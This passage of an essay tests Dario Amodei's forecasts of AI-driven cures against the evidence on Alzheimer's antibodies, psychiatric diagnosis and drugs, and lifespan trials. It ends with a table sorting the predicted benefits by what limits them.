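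Researchers disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit of amyloid-targeting antibodies. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, April 2026) is a Cochrane review. HealthDay's *Amyloid-Beta-Targeted MAbs Have Little Impact in MCI, Mild Alzheimer Disease Dementia* (2026) reports that the review combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants and found a standardized effect of only 0.12 on the severity of dementia. A trial needs about 1,100 patients per group to detect a benefit that small. The antibodies also probably increase the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain.

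Eisai, which makes lecanemab, objected in Newsmax's *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit* (2026) that the review had combined its drug with older ones that failed. That is a fair objection to the 0.12 figure, but lecanemab's own 0.45 points is also below the 1 to 2 points that researchers usually consider the smallest difference that matters to a patient.

Lecanemab's defenders reply that this threshold applies to changes in one person, not to differences between group averages. An average of 0.45 could hide a large benefit for some patients and none for others. *Machine Learning and Multimodal Biomarker Discovery in Alzheimer’s Disease* calls the slowing modest but clinically meaningful. On either view, these drugs fall far short of the prevention that Amodei forecasts.

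The disappointing results leave the cause of Alzheimer's uncertain. Amyloid may do its damage before symptoms appear, in which case the drugs come too late, or it may be only one of several causes. Nonino and colleagues want researchers to study other mechanisms. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, still thinks amyloid is worth pursuing but expects patients to need a combination of treatments, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect, Cochrane review finds*. Diranersen's results are consistent with tau mattering too, but they come from a Phase 2 trial. Volpe says the comparison group was "initially assigned the placebo", so some of those patients may since have started the drug, which would blur the comparison.

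Amodei thinks Alzheimer's is "exactly the type of problem" that better measurement can solve, and better measurements are arriving without general AI. A blood test for p-tau217, a form of tau, can already help identify amyloid in people with symptoms. Eli Lilly's *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026) says such tests are about as good as brain scans at confirming the disease in people without symptoms, though regulators have not approved them for that use. Doctors could use a cheap test to find people for prevention trials.

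A general model could compare theories across thousands of conflicting papers, as Co-Scientist did with the spread of bacterial DNA, and suggest which combination of proteins to target. This may be the strongest case on Amodei's list for a general system, because nobody knows which narrow question to ask. People could still choose and run the experiments, so the case for autonomy is weaker.

Testing prevention is slow even when the drug already exists. Lilly began testing donanemab in people without symptoms in 2021, and *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* ("Alzheimer's changes its paradigm and prepares the ground for treatment"; Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that the trial was still studying prevention in September 2026. If powerful AI identified the real cause of the disease in its first year, developers would still need a safe drug and a trial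 of perhaps five years or more. A cure that targets the cause could just fit within Amodei's ten years if everything worked the first time.

### Mental illness: nothing to measure but symptoms

Psychiatrists have no blood test or brain scan for diagnosing depression or schizophrenia, so they ask about symptoms and observe behavior. Under the American diagnostic manual, depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom.

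Doctors also disagree about which disorder a patient has. When the manual was tested in clinics, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for depression. If a diagnosis covers several illnesses with different causes, a drug that cured one of them might look weak in a trial that included patients with all of them.

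Researchers have used specialized models to look for better markers in brain scans, genes and speech. In 2022 researchers who analyzed scans from about 50,000 people reported that links between brain features and behavior were so weak that studies need thousands of participants to find them reliably. Machine learning can find weak patterns in large datasets, but if psychiatrists disagree about which patients have depression, a model trained on their diagnoses learns from inconsistent labels.

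The newest type of schizophrenia drug is better evidence for Amodei. In 1997 researchers reported that xanomeline, which Eli Lilly was testing for Alzheimer's, reduced hallucinations and delusions. But it also caused severe nausea and other side effects. A small company later combined it with trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain. The FDA approved the combination in September 2024, 27 years after the first report. In one five-week trial, patients' symptom scores fell by 21.2 points on the drug and 11.6 on placebo.

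A general model that knew pharmacology well could plausibly have suggested adding trospium in the late 1990s. No specialized program would have been searching for it, and autonomy would have added little, since people still had to run the trials. Patients on placebo improved more than half as much as those on the drug, which also shows how hard psychiatric drugs are to assess.

Amodei's "AI coach" needs a general model for a different reason: it has to hold a conversation. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, Dartmouth researchers gave some participants access to Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for mental health. Among those with access who had depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%. But the comparison group only waited for treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from attention of any kind. A coach like this can be general without being autonomous, and Dartmouth staff monitored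 Therabot's messages.

Researchers can tell within weeks whether symptoms of depression or psychosis have improved, much sooner than they can tell whether Alzheimer's has been prevented. Showing that someone is cured takes longer, because both conditions often return after months or years without symptoms. A reliable marker of cure would speed this up, and finding one would probably do more to make Amodei's forecast come true than another hundred candidate drugs.

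### A doubled lifespan: success that nobody could confirm

Amodei concedes in a footnote that if scientists doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, "we may not know it yet". A 60-year-old who took the treatment in 2030 would not reach 150 until 2120.

An adult's chance of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years of age, so a drug that halved that chance at every age would add about eight years of life. Amodei forecasts an extra 75 years. Gaining that many by lowering death rates would take more than nine halvings, or a reduction of about 660-fold. No plausible set of cures for individual diseases would do that, so scientists would have to slow ageing itself to less than half its present pace, starting early in life.

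A trial could detect a smaller success. Suppose a drug halved the pace of ageing from age 70, when about 2% of Americans die each year. Death rates would start out the same in the treated and untreated groups, and after five years they would be about 20% lower among people taking the drug. To detect the difference, researchers would need to record about 2,700 deaths, which would mean following roughly 24,000 participants for five years. A rich government or company could run such a trial, but the result would show only that people in their seventies were dying less often.

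Even a modest ageing trial has been hard to start. In the mid-2010s, American researchers proposed giving metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years to see whether it delays several diseases of old age. A decade later they still had not raised all the money. Metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company would profit much from a good result.

Specialized AI already plays a central part in the search for faster ways to test treatments for ageing. In 2013 Steve Horvath published a "clock" that estimates a person's age from chemical tags at 353 places in their DNA, with a typical error of about 3.6 years. He built it with machine learning on data from thousands of samples. If such a clock could show whether a treatment slowed ageing, researchers could test many treatments quickly.

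Amodei wants markers that are "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A drug might remove the chemical tags a clock measures without making anyone live longer, so the clock could mislead researchers, as other surrogate endpoints have. General agents could invent better clocks and propose treatments, but checking a clock against deaths would still take years.

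### Sorting the benefits

Most of Amodei's predictions combine several achievements, each of which can face a different limit. The groupings below are judgments based on the cases above. "Plausibly faster" means a general system might shorten the work, but not that it must act without supervision.

| Judgment | Benefit | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largely reachable with specialized tools and human scientists | Preventives for well-understood infections | If human-led design kept failing against HIV or tuberculosis and agents found vaccines that worked, it would belong with the benefits that agents speed up |
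| Largely reachable with specialized tools and human scientists | Individualized vaccines for cancers that already respond to immune drugs | If making a batch for each patient stayed too expensive, money would become the main limit |
| Largely reachable with specialized tools and human scientists | Gene editing for single-gene liver diseases | If regulators kept requiring a full application for each mutation, time and money would become the main limits |
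| Plausibly faster with general agents | Treatments for cancers that resist current drugs | If shared patient data let specialized models explain the resistance, general agents would add less |
| Plausibly faster with general agents | Gene editing in the brain, muscles and other organs | If specialized models designed good carriers for those organs, human teams could do the rest |
| Plausibly faster with general agents | Finding the causes of Alzheimer's | If the donanemab prevention trial or a Phase 3 trial of a tau drug succeeded, researchers would already have a cause to work on |
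| Plausibly faster with general agents | Markers and new drugs for mental illness | If good candidates kept failing because diagnoses are unreliable, collecting better patient data would become the main limit |
| Limited mainly by time, money or delivery | Getting existing preventives to everyone who needs them | If cheap generics and steady funding arrived, the remaining problem would be inventing preventives for other infections |
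| Limited mainly by time, money or delivery | Embryo screening for single-gene diseases | If most couples could afford testing and fertility treatment, existing methods would be enough |
| Limited mainly by time, money or delivery | Proof that a treatment prevents Alzheimer's or most cancers | If researchers validated an early marker, agents could help to test many preventives quickly |
| Limited mainly by time, money or delivery | A confirmed doubling of lifespan | If a marker of ageing reliably predicted survival in treated people, agents could speed up the search, though confirmation would still take decades |
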